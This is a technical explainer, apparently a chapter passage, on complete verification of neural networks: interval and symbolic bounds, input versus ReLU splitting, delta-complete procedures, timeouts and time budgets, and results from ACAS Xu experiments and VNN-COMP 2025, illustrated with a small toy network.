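The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. On the toy network, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], so the first hidden neuron, 2x + 3y, lies in [11, 27] and the second, x + y, in [5, 11]. The output is the first minus the second, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 11 − 11 = 0 and an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22, although the true range is [6, 16]. An output of 22 would require the first neuron to equal 27, which happens only at (6, 5), and the second to equal 5, which happens only at (4, 1). Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the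 same x and y, a limitation called the dependency problem.

An upper bound of 22 cannot prove that the output is at most 20. If ReluVal halves the range of y once, at 3, the output bounds are [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half. Together they give [2, 20], which proves the property.

Halving x instead would give [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the half with x ≥ 5 would stay open. ReluVal therefore estimates how strongly each input affects the output and multiplies this by the width of the input's range. In the toy network, the product is 2 × 4 = 8 for y and 1 × 2 = 2 for x, so ReluVal halves y.

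ReluVal normally uses tighter bounds than these. It carries a formula in x and y through the network for as long as it can, instead of a pair of numbers. On the toy network, the formula at the output is x + 2y, which gives the exact range [6, 16] without splitting. But when a neuron is active on one part of the box and zero on another, ReluVal replaces its lower formula with zero and often its upper formula with a constant, and the dependency problem returns.

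In the 2018 experiments by Wang and colleagues, symbolic bounds reduced the average number of successive splits by 49 per cent and the running time by 99.99 per cent. Roughly halving the number of successive splits can reduce the running time by far more than half because each further level of splitting can double the number of boxes. A search that needs 28 levels instead of 14 can have up to 16,000 times as many boxes at its deepest level.

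Naive bounds are still useful for studying the stopping rule, because they make the toy network behave as larger networks do with symbolic bounds.

### How fast the bounds tighten

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting makes the bounds as accurate as anyone wants. Call the longest side of a box X its width, w(X), and suppose that the interval calculation never returns an output range wider than L·w(X), for some fixed number L. Now cut each input's range into N equal slices, compute bounds for every resulting box and take the union of the output ranges. The theorem states that the union is wider than the true output range by at most

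2L·w(X)/N.

Each small box is at most w(X)/N wide, so its computed output range is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That range contains at least one output that the network actually produces, so it can extend past either end of the true range by at most L·w(X)/N.

Splitting each of a network's d inputs into N slices gives N^d boxes. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues takes the union of only N of them, those with the same slice number for every input. In two dimensions, these boxes lie along a diagonal and miss most of the domain, so the theorem has to be read as taking the union of all N^d boxes.

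On a box with sides a and b, the toy network's naive output range is 3a + 4b wide. L is therefore 7, and since the domain's longest side is 4, the theorem bounds the excess by 56/N. The actual excess is 12/N. For N = 2, the four boxes together give [3, 19], which is 6 wider than [6, 16].

L is a constant of the interval calculation, and it can be much larger than the corresponding constant for the network itself. Changing both inputs of the toy network by δ changes its output by at most 3δ, yet L is 7 because of the dependency problem. Wang and colleagues argue that splitting should converge faster on stable networks, whose outputs change slowly. This is plausible for some networks, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A network may be stable because large positive and negative weights cancel each other out, and naive interval arithmetic doesn't account for that cancellation.

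The theorem also requires every side of the boxes to shrink. On the toy network, the naive upper bound exceeds the true maximum of a box by exactly a + b. A program that only halved y would keep x at its full width of 2, so its bound for the domain would never fall to 18.

### A true property that the search cannot prove

A square box of width w in the worst corner, where x goes up to 6 and y up to 5, has a naive upper bound of 16 + 2w. The search can therefore prove that the output is at most 16 + m once w is no larger than m/2, which eventually happens for any positive margin m. With a margin of 4, boxes of width 2 are narrow enough, while a margin of 0.01 requires a width of 0.005 in that corner.

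With a margin of zero, this never happens. The output is at most 16, but 16 + 2w is above 16 for every positive w, so dividing the corner box always leaves a smaller corner box that is still undecided. The midpoint tests cannot end the search either, because there is no counterexample to find.

The property "less than 16" is false, but the same search cannot show this. The only counterexample is the corner (6, 5), and no midpoint ever falls on a corner. The program can therefore keep splitting forever around the same point whether the property is true or false. ReluVal's bounds converge, as the theorem states, but convergence to within any chosen accuracy is not enough to decide a property when the worst output equals the limit.

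To end such a run, the program stops splitting a box once all its sides are at most a threshold width θ, and sets it aside as undecided. If it tests "at most 16" with square boxes and divides each undecided one into four, exactly two squares are undecided at every width w from 1 downwards. These are the corner square and its neighbour at lower x, with upper bounds of 16 + w and 16 + 2w. Together with the closed boxes, they prove that the output never exceeds 16 + 2θ, which is 16.02 when θ = 0.01.

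To support this conclusion, the program only has to report the highest upper bound among the boxes it could not close, not the true maximum. An engineer who can tolerate 16.02 then has a proof of a slightly weaker safety property, which is more useful than "unknown".

The undecided boxes also show that the margin is small. Over a square of width w, the naive bounds are 7w apart, so if the upper bound exceeds the limit, every output in the square must be above the limit minus 7w. In the example, the two squares left at θ = 0.01 contain only outputs above 15.93. A run that ends at a width threshold has found either a violation it could not confirm or a place where the network comes close to one. How close depends on L. For a large network with loose bounds, L might be a million instead of 7, and even θ = 10^-6 would then reveal little about the margin.

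When Wang and colleagues looked for all the violating ranges of three ACAS Xu properties, they had ReluVal split the input until the pieces were shorter than 10^-6. In the test that varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000, this gave 262,144 pieces, each about a centimetre long if the distance is in feet. Only one piece remained undecided in that test and one in another, while two remained in the test with two separate violating ranges. These pieces presumably lie where a safe range meets a violating one, since the output crosses the limit there and the margin is zero.

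A verifier can also stop once it has bounded the worst output accurately enough. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe verification as branch and bound, a standard method for finding the best value of a function. The program tracks the worst output it has observed and the worst output its bounds still allow. It discards boxes that cannot contain anything worse than it has observed, splits the others, and stops when the two values differ by less than a chosen ε.

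On the toy network, the midpoint of the corner square gives 16 − 1.5w and the upper bound is 16 + 2w, so the gap is 3.5w. An ε of 0.01 would require a width below about 0.003. The result is a range for the worst output, which can be compared with any limit. Because ε is in the units of the output, this rule also avoids the problem θ has when one input is in feet and another in radians. If a program needs only a yes-or-no answer, it can replace the observed worst output with the limit, as Bunel and colleagues also propose. It then closes more boxes early, but with input splitting may again run forever when the margin is zero.

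### Accepting near violations as an answer

There is a way to make a search of this kind always end with one of two answers. It has to be allowed to return a point that almost breaks the property. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked this out for numerical constraints in general, before anyone applied it to neural networks. They choose a tolerance δ and ask the program for one of two results:

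- "unsat", which means that the original constraints have no solution.
- "δ-sat", which means that the constraints have a solution if each may be missed by up to δ.

A program is δ-complete if it always stops and returns a correct one of these two answers. When both are correct, it may return either.

Suppose δ = 1 on the toy network. If the property is "at most 20", the query is for an output above 20, and the weakened query is for an output above 19. Neither has a solution, so the only correct answer is "unsat". If the property is "less than 15", only "δ-sat" is correct, because counterexamples exist. The property "at most 16" is no longer a hard case, because both "unsat" and "δ-sat" are correct when no output is above 16 but some are above 15.

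The algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse discards parts of a box that cannot contain a solution and splits the rest. When a surviving box is narrower than a threshold ε on every side, the algorithm answers "sat", which the user has to read as "δ-sat". They prove that a suitable ε exists for every δ, provided that the discarding step never enlarges a box, never removes a real solution and never keeps a box that its own bounds rule out.

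Their theorem also implicitly requires the bounds to tighten as the box shrinks. Otherwise, a tiny box might survive only because its bounds are loose. Naive interval arithmetic meets this condition, with the constant L from the convergence theorem. For the toy network, a threshold of θ gives δ = 7θ.

Gao and colleagues also prove that a method that uses only samples can in principle solve the problem. The program evaluates the constraints on a grid so fine that the functions can hardly change between neighbouring points. If no grid point comes close to satisfying them, there is no solution anywhere. For example, the toy network's output at the domain's midpoint, (5, 3), is 11, and no input differs from that point by more than 2 in either coordinate. The output can change by at most three times that amount, or 6, so it never exceeds 17, and one sample is enough to prove that it is at most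 20. The method is impractical with many inputs, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with their number.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, brought δ-completeness to neural networks with Charon, a verifier that checks the robustness of image classifiers. For each box, Charon first searches for a counterexample, using gradient descent to minimise the correct class's score minus the highest other score. An input is a counterexample if this difference is zero or less. If Charon finds none, it tries to prove the box safe, and if that fails, it splits the box.

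In this form the search may never end, because gradient descent can get stuck at a harmless input even in a very small box. Anderson and colleagues therefore change the test so that Charon stops as soon as the difference is at most δ. They call the input it returns a δ-counterexample. The δ limits the difference in scores, not the distance from the input to a real counterexample, which may not exist.

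The toy network, with the property "at most 16", shows why this guarantees that the splitting ends. Suppose the program tests a point in a square of width w and does not stop, because the output there is below 16 − δ. The naive bounds are 7w apart, so the upper bound is below 16 − δ + 7w. Once w is at most δ/7, this is no more than 16, and the program can close the square. With δ = 0.07, the splitting ends once the squares are at most 0.01 wide, however badly the search for counterexamples performs.

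For the general proof, Anderson and colleagues assume that the computed output region shrinks at least in proportion to the box, and that each split reduces the box's diameter by at least a fixed factor. They suggest that the second assumption is easy to enforce by keeping the cut away from the edge of the box. That isn't quite enough, because if a program only ever halves y, the diameter of its boxes never falls below their width in x. Always halving the longest side does satisfy the assumption.

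The drawback of the guarantee is that Charon may report a near violation of a property it could have proved. Suppose the property is "at most 16.05" and δ is 0.07. Gradient descent would go to the corner (6, 5), where the output is 16. Because this is within 0.07 of the limit, Charon would return the point before attempting any proof, although ordinary bisection could prove the property with boxes of width 0.025. A user who gets a δ-counterexample should therefore check it against the exact property. If the point violates the exact property, the property is false. Otherwise, it is still undecided, and the user can run Charon again with a smaller δ.

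Gao and colleagues defend such answers by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This argument is convincing when the output is a physical quantity, such as a steering angle, and δ is smaller than anything the aircraft could respond to. It is less convincing for ACAS Xu, where the outputs are scores and only their order matters. The system's advice is still correct if the right score is lower, even if only by 0.001.

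Charon's experiments show that it is worth searching harder for a counterexample in each box. Charon found violations in 123 of 585 robustness problems for image classifiers. Within the same limit of 1,000 seconds, Reluplex, the older constraint solver, found one and ReluVal found none. Testing the midpoint of a box may work well with five inputs, but with hundreds of pixels the midpoint is unlikely to be a counterexample even if the box contains many.

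### What narrow boxes cost

The width a proof requires matters because narrower boxes mean more boxes to check, and each check takes computation. The table shows what happens on the toy network when all boxes are squares of the same size.

| Width of the squares | Limit they prove | Squares needed to cover the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 16.02 | 80,000 |
| 0.005 | 16.01 | 320,000 |

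Each time the width falls by a factor of 10, the number of squares rises by a factor of 100. With five inputs, the number of boxes would rise by a factor of 100,000. If a program cuts each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into 100 slices, it has to bound the output on 10^10 boxes. At 100,000 boxes a second, this would take more than a day for one property on one network. Halving the remaining excess would take 32 times as many boxes.

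The width of 10^-6 in the ReluVal tests was practical only because each test confined the search to a small part of the input space. The distance test fixed the other four inputs. If all five inputs had varied and ReluVal had cut each into 262,144 pieces, there would have been 2^90 boxes, or about 10^27.

A program rarely has to make all boxes equally small. Suppose it is used to prove the limit 16.01 on the toy network. It first cuts the domain into two squares of width 2, then repeatedly divides only the undecided squares into four. It closes most of the domain while the squares are still large, and goes down to a width of 0.004 only next to the corner (6, 5). It examines 66 squares instead of 320,000.

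This network is an easy case, because its output falls off steadily from a single worst point. ReLU networks can also have regions where the output is constant. If the output were 16 on the whole domain and the bounds were as loose as before, the program would have to reduce every box to a width of 0.005. The number of boxes depends on how much of the domain has a small margin and how small the margin is there. Nobody knows this in advance, so it is hard to predict whether a run with a given θ will take seconds or years.

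The number of inputs also explains why ReluVal did much worse on images. Wang and colleagues tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, one per pixel. When every pixel could change by up to 1 unit, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe. At 2 units it proved 721 safe, and at larger changes the share fell quickly towards zero while the number of timeouts rose. Some of the images it didn't prove safe may have had counterexamples, but a program also cannot practically narrow the domain along all 784 inputs.

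### Splitting on the neurons

A verifier can avoid width thresholds by splitting on the ReLUs, as nnenum does. If a neuron is active on one part of the box and zero on another, the verifier treats the two parts as separate cases, and the neuron is linear in each. Once the verifier has done this for every such neuron, the network is linear in each case, and the remaining question is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard methods solve exactly.

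This process is finite because k undecided neurons give at most 2^k cases, and each case has a definite answer even if the margin is zero. The toy network needs no splitting because both neurons are always active. Solving a single linear program shows that the maximum of x + 2y is 16. This proves the property "at most 16", which no amount of halving with naive bounds could prove.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and another early verifier, Planet, both work this way and fit the same branch-and-bound scheme as input splitting. The methods differ in how they divide a problem and how they compute bounds. Unlike input splitting, ReLU splitting always ends after finitely many splits, but in the worst case it has to go through every on-off pattern. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that means 2^300 cases, which is no more practical than 2^90 boxes. In either method, good bounds settle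 most cases long before the splitting gets that far.

But the order of the splits matters for programs that rely on approximate formulas. *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x in [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives x, and the second receives 4 times the first neuron's output, minus 1. While the first neuron is undecided, the program has only approximate formulas for the second neuron's input, and the upper one is 2x + 1.

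Suppose the program splits on the second neuron first, using this formula. In the case where 2x + 1 is at least zero, the split narrows x to between −0.5 and 1, but the second neuron may still be either active or zero. When the program then splits on the first neuron, the second is still undecided for x between 0 and 1, and the proof fails even though the program has split on each neuron once.

If the program starts with the first neuron, two splits are enough. For negative x, the first neuron returns zero and the second receives −1, so both are decided. For all other x, the program can now compute the second neuron's input exactly, as 4x − 1, and a second split at x = 1/4 decides that neuron.

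Yin and colleagues turn this into a rule for their verifier, LayerSAR. It always splits on a neuron in the earliest layer that still has undecided neurons. All earlier layers are linear by then, so the formula for that neuron's input is exact, and each split decides at least one more neuron. If d neurons are undecided after the first pass, LayerSAR finishes after at most d successive splits. They point out that halving the input ranges offers no such guarantee.

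In its developers' 2022 tests on a desktop computer, LayerSAR decided all 180 combinations of properties 1 to 4 and the 45 ACAS Xu networks in 188 seconds. Neurify, the verifier it was built on, took 21,443 seconds and left five undecided after an hour each. The total for nnenum was 400 seconds. These timings are out of date, and the order of splitting can't explain all of the speedup over Neurify because it was only one of several changes.

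Which way of splitting is better depends on the network. ACAS Xu has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so a program that halves input ranges has far fewer options at each split than one that splits on ReLUs. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and 1,024 ReLUs, which largely removes that advantage. A designer who expects a margin of exactly zero, for instance because the network caps its output at the limit, has a strong reason to prefer ReLU splitting regardless of the number of inputs.

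### Cutting along slanted planes

Halving an input range always cuts a box parallel to its sides, but the boundary between a ReLU's two regimes usually runs at an angle. DCut, the verifier in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026), can therefore cut the input domain along these boundaries using hyperplanes, which are the equivalent of straight lines or flat planes in any number of dimensions.

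They explain the idea with a network that returns the larger of two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron receives x, the second receives y − x, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. The property, that the output is at most 1, is true with a margin of zero.

Here symbolic bounds fail in the same way as naive bounds do on the toy network. Over the whole domain, the second neuron can be active or zero, and its linear approximation gives the output an upper bound of 1.5. On a square of width w at the corner (1, 1), the bound is 1 + w/2. However often the program halves the ranges of x and y, the diagonal x = y still runs through that square, so the neuron stays undecided and the bound stays above 1.

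A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem. Where y is at least x, the second neuron is active and the output is x + (y − x) = y. Where y is at most x, that neuron returns zero and the output is x. In both cases the output is at most 1.

DCut's bounding method requires a box, but such a cut produces two triangles. DCut therefore introduces new coordinates, one of which is proportional to y − x, and uses a linear program to find the range of each. The box in the new coordinates is larger than the triangle, so the first bound DCut computes is still 1.5. But this pass establishes that the second neuron is active. Using this fact, DCut repeats the calculation in the original coordinates and gets an upper bound of 1.

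A monotonicity test would also settle this example. The output never falls when x or y rises, so its maximum is at (1, 1), where it is 1. ReluVal has such a test, but its published condition requires the slope to be strictly positive or negative, and here the slope can be zero. Slanted cuts are more general because they also help where the output rises in some parts of the domain and falls in others.

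Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, running both on the same computer. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.53 per cent of the instances (combinations of a network and a property), and sometimes far fewer. On one instance of property 3, DCut needed 64 proved pieces to cover the domain and ReluVal needed 33,000. On an instance of property 1, DCut needed 17,532 and ReluVal 621,592.

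Yet DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent of the instances, because its linear programs require much more computation for each piece. It finished within 10 seconds in about nine out of ten instances, and the longest run took 146 seconds. The average depth at which it proved pieces safe was lower than ReluVal's in 45.82 per cent of the instances, and the same or greater in the rest. Hjort and Rezine compared DCut only with ReluVal, which was eight years old by then, to isolate the effect of the cuts. They leave to future work the question of whether slanted cuts would also help a leading verifier with much better bounds.

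DCut doesn't guarantee that the search will end either. For a neuron in a later layer, it often has only a lower and an upper formula for the neuron's input, and these may differ. It then creates up to three pieces: one where the lower formula is at least zero, one where the upper formula is at most zero, and one in between. The neuron is decided in the first two but may remain undecided in the third. If DCut always chose a neuron from the first undecided layer, as LayerSAR does, the two formulas would coincide and the piece in between would shrink to the boundary between the other two. With its current rule for choosing neurons, DCut can keep producing undecided pieces indefinitely.

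## Stopping at a timeout

A timeout shows only that a program did not settle the question with the method, computer and time it had. The network may be safe, or it may have a counterexample that the program did not find.

In research on ACAS Xu, verifiers have failed to reach a verdict both on properties that hold and on properties that have counterexamples. Reluplex ran for more than five days on one property without a verdict, and in 2018 Wang and colleagues proved the same property with ReluVal in about four hours on a single 8-core machine. In Das and Mohalik's 2021 experiments, ReluVal's successor, Neurify, timed out on property 2 for networks 3_2 and 3_7, while FFN found counterexamples in about 5 seconds and 0.9 seconds, respectively.

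Sometimes a program's record suggests which verdict is more likely after a timeout. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) gave Neurify and Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, an hour and eight processor cores for each of 180 ACAS Xu instances. Neurify proved 133 safe and found violations in 39, while the best version of Marabou proved 131 safe and found violations in 45. So at least six of the eight instances that Neurify left open had violations. Wu and colleagues explain that Neurify looks for counterexamples by random sampling, so finding one depends on luck.

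NNV showed the reverse pattern in the 2025 competition. It gave no verdict on 76 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, and 68 of these were safe, so a missing verdict from NNV suggested safety rather than a violation. An engineer could use such a record to guess, but the guess would depend on how the program had failed on similar networks and would prove nothing about the network being checked.

### Time limits in the 2025 competition

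The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 capped the sum of the instance time limits in each benchmark at six hours. The benchmark's proposer could divide this into, for example, six limits of an hour or 100 limits of 3.6 minutes. Kaulen and colleagues give a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, which adds up to 24 seconds less than six hours. A benchmark of small sentence classifiers had 1,080 instances, so each got only 20 seconds. The limits therefore depend heavily on the number of instances, and a timeout at 116 seconds does not mean that the problem is hard by any absolute standard.

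Not every program had exactly 116 seconds, because the organisers used tiny networks to measure how long each one took to start and adjusted its limits accordingly. Startup took 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 14.2 for NNV, which presumably explains how NNV got credit for a proof after 118 seconds. The teams also chose between cloud computers of equal cost. For example, nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors without a graphics card, while αβ-CROWN, the overall winner, had 32 and a graphics card.

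Seven programs competed on ACAS Xu:

| Program | Correct "unsat" | Correct "sat" | No correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| αβ-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 1 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 25 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 76 |

The last column can include crashes and "unknown" answers as well as timeouts. For SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers rest on sampling, it also includes one wrong verdict.

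On one of the violated instances, nnenum found a counterexample in 1.2 seconds and αβ-CROWN in 6.6, including startup. NeuralSAT needed 114 seconds, so a slightly lower limit would have turned its correct answer into a timeout. PyRAT, NNV and SobolBox gave no verdict. On one of the safe instances, nnenum proved safety in 1.3 seconds and PyRAT in 8.4, but CORA, NNV and SobolBox gave no verdict.

These results also cast doubt on Das and Mohalik's 2021 count of 51 violated ACAS Xu instances, which was based on nnenum's verdicts. In 2025, nnenum and two other verifiers found 47 violations and proved all the other instances safe. Unless the properties differed in some detail, at least four of the 51 have no counterexample. Those instances may include some of the eight on which FFN often found nothing.

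### Searching first and proving afterwards

A program that can both search and prove has to divide its time between the two. In 2025 NNV did so in stages:

1. It ran the network on a fixed number of inputs and reported "sat" if one of them was a counterexample.
2. Otherwise it computed a region that enclosed all possible outputs, using a fast but coarse method.
3. If that region was too large to prove the property, it tried a tighter approximation.
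4. Where possible, it finished with an exact analysis, which ran until it verified the property or time ran out.

NNV's developers varied the proof stages between benchmarks, depending on factors such as network size. On the first 100 ACAS Xu instances, NNV took 16 to 17 seconds to report each violation it found. About 14 of those seconds were startup time, so the initial search took only two or three.

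Working in stages has a drawback when the search misses a violation. NNV found 39 of the 47 violations, and on the other eight it still had about 100 seconds for its proof stages. The approximate methods could not have settled these eight instances however long they ran, because an enclosure that contains every output can never prove a false property. Only the exact analysis could still have found the violations.

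ReluVal and Charon avoid strictly separate stages by testing points in each box before splitting it. As the boxes get smaller, the tests reach parts of the domain that the first search may have missed. In a staged program, a longer search would find more violations but leave less time for proofs. The best way to divide the time depends on how many of the networks are unsafe, which is usually what the user wants to find out.

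### Splitting a problem after a timeout

A timeout does not have to end the whole run. Marabou can divide the problem and try the pieces separately. Wu and colleagues call this method split-and-conquer. It uses a queue of pieces, each with its own time budget:

1. Divide the problem into N₀ pieces and give each a budget of T₀ seconds.
2. Take the next piece from the queue and run the verifier on it.
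3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, stop and report "sat".
4. If it proves the piece safe, go on to the next piece.
5. If it times out, divide the piece into N smaller ones, multiply their budget by a factor F and put them in the queue.
6. If the queue is empty, report "unsat".

In their experiments, N₀ was the number of processors, N was 4 and F was 1.5. They set the first budget, in seconds, to a tenth of the network's size. If that size is the number of ReLUs, an ACAS Xu piece would start with a budget of 30 seconds.

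Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, use a simpler version, also with Marabou. They first give the verifier 5 seconds for the whole domain. After each timeout, they halve the widest input range and multiply the time allowed for each half by 1.5, which gives 7.5 seconds after the first split and 11.25 after the second.

The verdicts on the pieces combine as they do for ReluVal's boxes. One counterexample is enough for "sat", and "unsat" requires proofs that cover the domain. If the verifier has found no counterexample and at least one piece is still open when the total time runs out, the result is "timeout".

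Suppose we ask whether the toy network's output is always less than 15, and the program splits the domain at y = 3. The largest output in the lower half is 12. If the program proves that half safe but runs out of time on the upper half, it returns "timeout" for the whole domain. In this example, the upper half does contain counterexamples. The program can't return "unsat" while any piece, however small, is undecided, but its proofs for the other pieces remain valid.

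A timeout on a box no longer matters once both of its halves have been proved free of counterexamples, provided the halves together cover the whole box. If one half contained only y < 3 and the other only y > 3, a counterexample at exactly y = 3 would be in neither. Marabou's splits avoid this by including the boundary in at least one piece.

### Why the budgets grow

If every piece got the same 5 seconds, the splitting might never end. Wu and colleagues found that some splits produced pieces that took about as long as the original problem, or longer. With a growing budget, pieces eventually get enough time even if they don't become easier. If the budget starts at 5 seconds and grows by a factor of 1.5 with each split, each piece gets 288 seconds after ten splits. If the verifier can settle every piece within 250 seconds, no piece needs more than ten splits.

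The bound limits the number of successive splits, not the total time. If every piece timed out, halving would double the number of pieces at each level and multiply the timeout per piece by 1.5, so each level would take three times as long as the one before. With four pieces per split, each level would take six times as long.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, on a safe network, fewer than 1/N of the calls to the verifier time out. Each call checks either one of the N₀ initial pieces or one of the N smaller pieces that replace a piece after a timeout. If t calls time out, there are N₀ + Nt calls in total, so t is less than 1/N of the total. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out.

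However, the wasted share of the time can be much larger than the wasted share of the calls, because a call that times out runs for the full time limit. Suppose a piece times out after 30 seconds and its four parts take one second each. One call in five was wasted, but it took 30 of the 34 seconds.

Elsaleh and colleagues recover some of this loss by keeping what the verifier derived before it timed out. Marabou splits on ReLUs within each piece, and it may find, for example, that no counterexample in the box can have one particular neuron active and another inactive. They call such an impossible combination a conflict. The conflict also holds in each half of the box, so the program can skip that combination when it searches the halves. A conflict found in one half can't be applied to the whole box, because the combination may be possible in the other half.

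They tested the method on 491 problems from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Each problem needed at least one split and had a time limit of 1,200 seconds. Keeping the conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The version that kept them also solved the two problems on which the other version timed out. If those two timeouts were counted as 1,200 seconds each, they added only about 5 seconds to the average, so most of the gain came from problems that both versions solved.

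Like ReluVal, Marabou does much worse with input splitting when there are many inputs. Wu and colleagues tested Marabou on 500 robustness problems for networks that take images as input, with between 128 and 2,048 inputs. On one core, without splitting the problem, it proved 281 safe within an hour. With input splitting and eight cores, it proved only 188. Halving the range of one pixel usually fixes few neurons as active or inactive, so each half of the problem is hardly easier than the whole. Splitting by ReLUs instead raised the number of proofs to 328.

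### The order of the search

On a safe network the program has to prove every piece, so the order in which it takes them has little effect on the total time. The program can stop at the first counterexample on a violated network, so the order may determine whether it finds one before the timeout.

The toy network gives an extreme example. Suppose the property is again "less than 15", and the program uses naive bounds, tests the midpoint of each open box and halves the box as before. It finds the counterexample (5.5, 4.75) in the fifth box if it always goes on to the upper half of the box it has just split, but not until the 21st if it works through the boxes level by level, lower halves first.

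If it instead finishes everything in each lower half before turning to the upper half, it never finds a counterexample. After proving the inputs with y ≤ 4 safe, it reaches the square with x in [4, 5] and y in [4, 5]. The largest output there is exactly 15, at the corner (5, 5). The program can neither hit this counterexample nor close the boxes around it, so it keeps halving them, as it does at the corner (6, 5) with the property "less than 16". All the other counterexamples have x > 5, and it never gets to them. Every run times out, whatever the budget, although 1/32 of the domain violates the property.

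Elsaleh and colleagues' input-splitting procedure also finishes the lower half before starting the upper one. Marabou can settle such a corner exactly, so this endless loop need not occur, but working in this order can still use up the time. Suppose the calls on the whole domain and on every lower half time out. The first eleven calls then take 855 seconds and the twelfth is allowed 432, so the 1,200-second limit ends the run during the twelfth call, before the program has examined the upper half of the first split separately. Wu and colleagues' queue reduces this risk because new pieces wait behind those already in it.

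When the program splits on ReLUs, it can also choose whether to try the active or the inactive case first. Wu and colleagues base this choice on what they call polarity. If the input to a ReLU lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, its polarity is

p = (a + b) / (b − a).

For a range from −2 to 1, p is −1/3. The inactive side is wider, so Marabou tries it first, on the assumption that the wider side is more likely to contain a counterexample. This is a reasonable guess, but the only counterexample may be on the narrower side.

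Across 680 problems, the rule raised the number of violations found within the hour from 101 to 105 and the number of proofs from 458 to 461. The order of the cases may not account for all of this small gain. Marabou also uses the rule when it repairs a candidate solution that does not match a ReLU's behaviour, which may explain why the number of proofs rose too.

The choice of split can matter as much as the order. Wu and colleagues compare a split into parts that take 10 and 300 seconds with one into parts that take 150 and 160. Both take 310 seconds in total, but two processors finish the uneven split after 300 seconds and the even one after 160. With a limit of 200 seconds, the verifier would prove a safe network safe with the even split but time out with the uneven one.

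### Giving up before the limit

Many runs that end in a timeout show signs of it much earlier. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) train a model to recognise these runs and stop them. They test it with three verifiers (αβ-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval) on robustness problems for image classifiers, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

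Some of the model's information is available near the start of a run:

- the gap between the network's two highest class scores on the original image
- the first bounds on the output
- how close an initial search came to a counterexample
- the number of ReLUs that could still be either active or inactive

The rest, which changes as the verifier works, includes the number of branches, the share already proved, the depth of the search tree, the current output bounds and how long the latest batch of calculations took.

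Every ten seconds, a random forest, which averages the predictions of 200 decision trees, uses these figures to predict whether the verifier will finish within the limit. Each checkpoint has its own forest, trained on earlier runs with the same verifier and benchmark. If the forest predicts a timeout with more than 99 per cent confidence, the program stops the run and reports "unknown".

On average this saved 64 per cent of the running time. The average gives equal weight to each of the 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark, whether it took one hour or ninety. Total graphics-card time fell by 77 per cent, from about 1,072 hours to 242. Neither figure includes the time needed to produce the training data, which requires runs that continue until they finish or reach the full limit.

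Early stopping also lost 41 (0.3 per cent) of the 13,348 solutions that the three verifiers found without it, counting each verifier's solutions separately. The losses were uneven across benchmarks. On one, αβ-CROWN normally solved 979 of 980 problems in 1.26 hours. Early stopping saved about a quarter of an hour there and lost ten solutions; the model had only one timeout to learn from. On another benchmark, VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 solutions, but its running time fell from 54 hours to about 6.

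The forests predict whether a run will finish, not whether the network is safe. A run they stop gives even less information about the network than an ordinary timeout, because the verifier might have reached a verdict in the remaining time. Early stopping makes sense for someone who has thousands of problems to check and can use the saved hours on others. It would not have helped in the 2025 competition, because programs could not transfer unused time between instances and got no bonus for speed.

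### Timeouts inside a larger analysis

Some programs call a verifier many times and need a rule for what to do when a call times out. Elsaleh and colleagues describe two such cases.

In one kind of search, the program looks for the largest change to an image that cannot alter the network's answer. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the size of that change. A proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer raises the lower bound, and a counterexample lowers the upper bound. A timeout leaves both where they are, and the program tries a different size. The bounds remain correct, but they may never get close together. For a digit classifier, the program reached the required precision within the time limit on only 185 of 1,000 images, even with learned conflicts.

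In the other case, the program explains a network's answer by looking for a small set of pixels whose values guarantee it. It tries releasing groups of pixels, which lets them take any value, and uses the verifier to check whether the answer could then change. It releases a group permanently only if the verifier proves that the answer stays the same. If the verifier times out, the program proceeds as if the verifier had found a counterexample, and tries smaller groups or keeps the pixels fixed. The pixels that remain fixed still guarantee the answer, but there may be more of them than necessary. Treating the timeout as a proof would risk releasing a pixel that can change the answer.

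## How much of the domain an unfinished search has proved safe

A verifier that stops at a width threshold or a timeout keeps the proofs it has already made. It leaves some boxes proved safe, some in which it has found a counterexample, and some undecided. The proven share is the fraction of the domain's volume in the boxes proved safe. Every input in those boxes satisfies the property, and a longer search can only add to them. The proven share gives no information about the rest of the domain, which may be entirely safe or full of counterexamples. A falsifier such as FFN has a proven share of zero however long it runs.

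### The proven share on the toy network

Suppose the property is again that f is less than 15. The program divides the domain into equal squares, computes naive interval bounds for each square and tests its midpoint. On a square of width w, the naive upper bound exceeds the true maximum by 2w.

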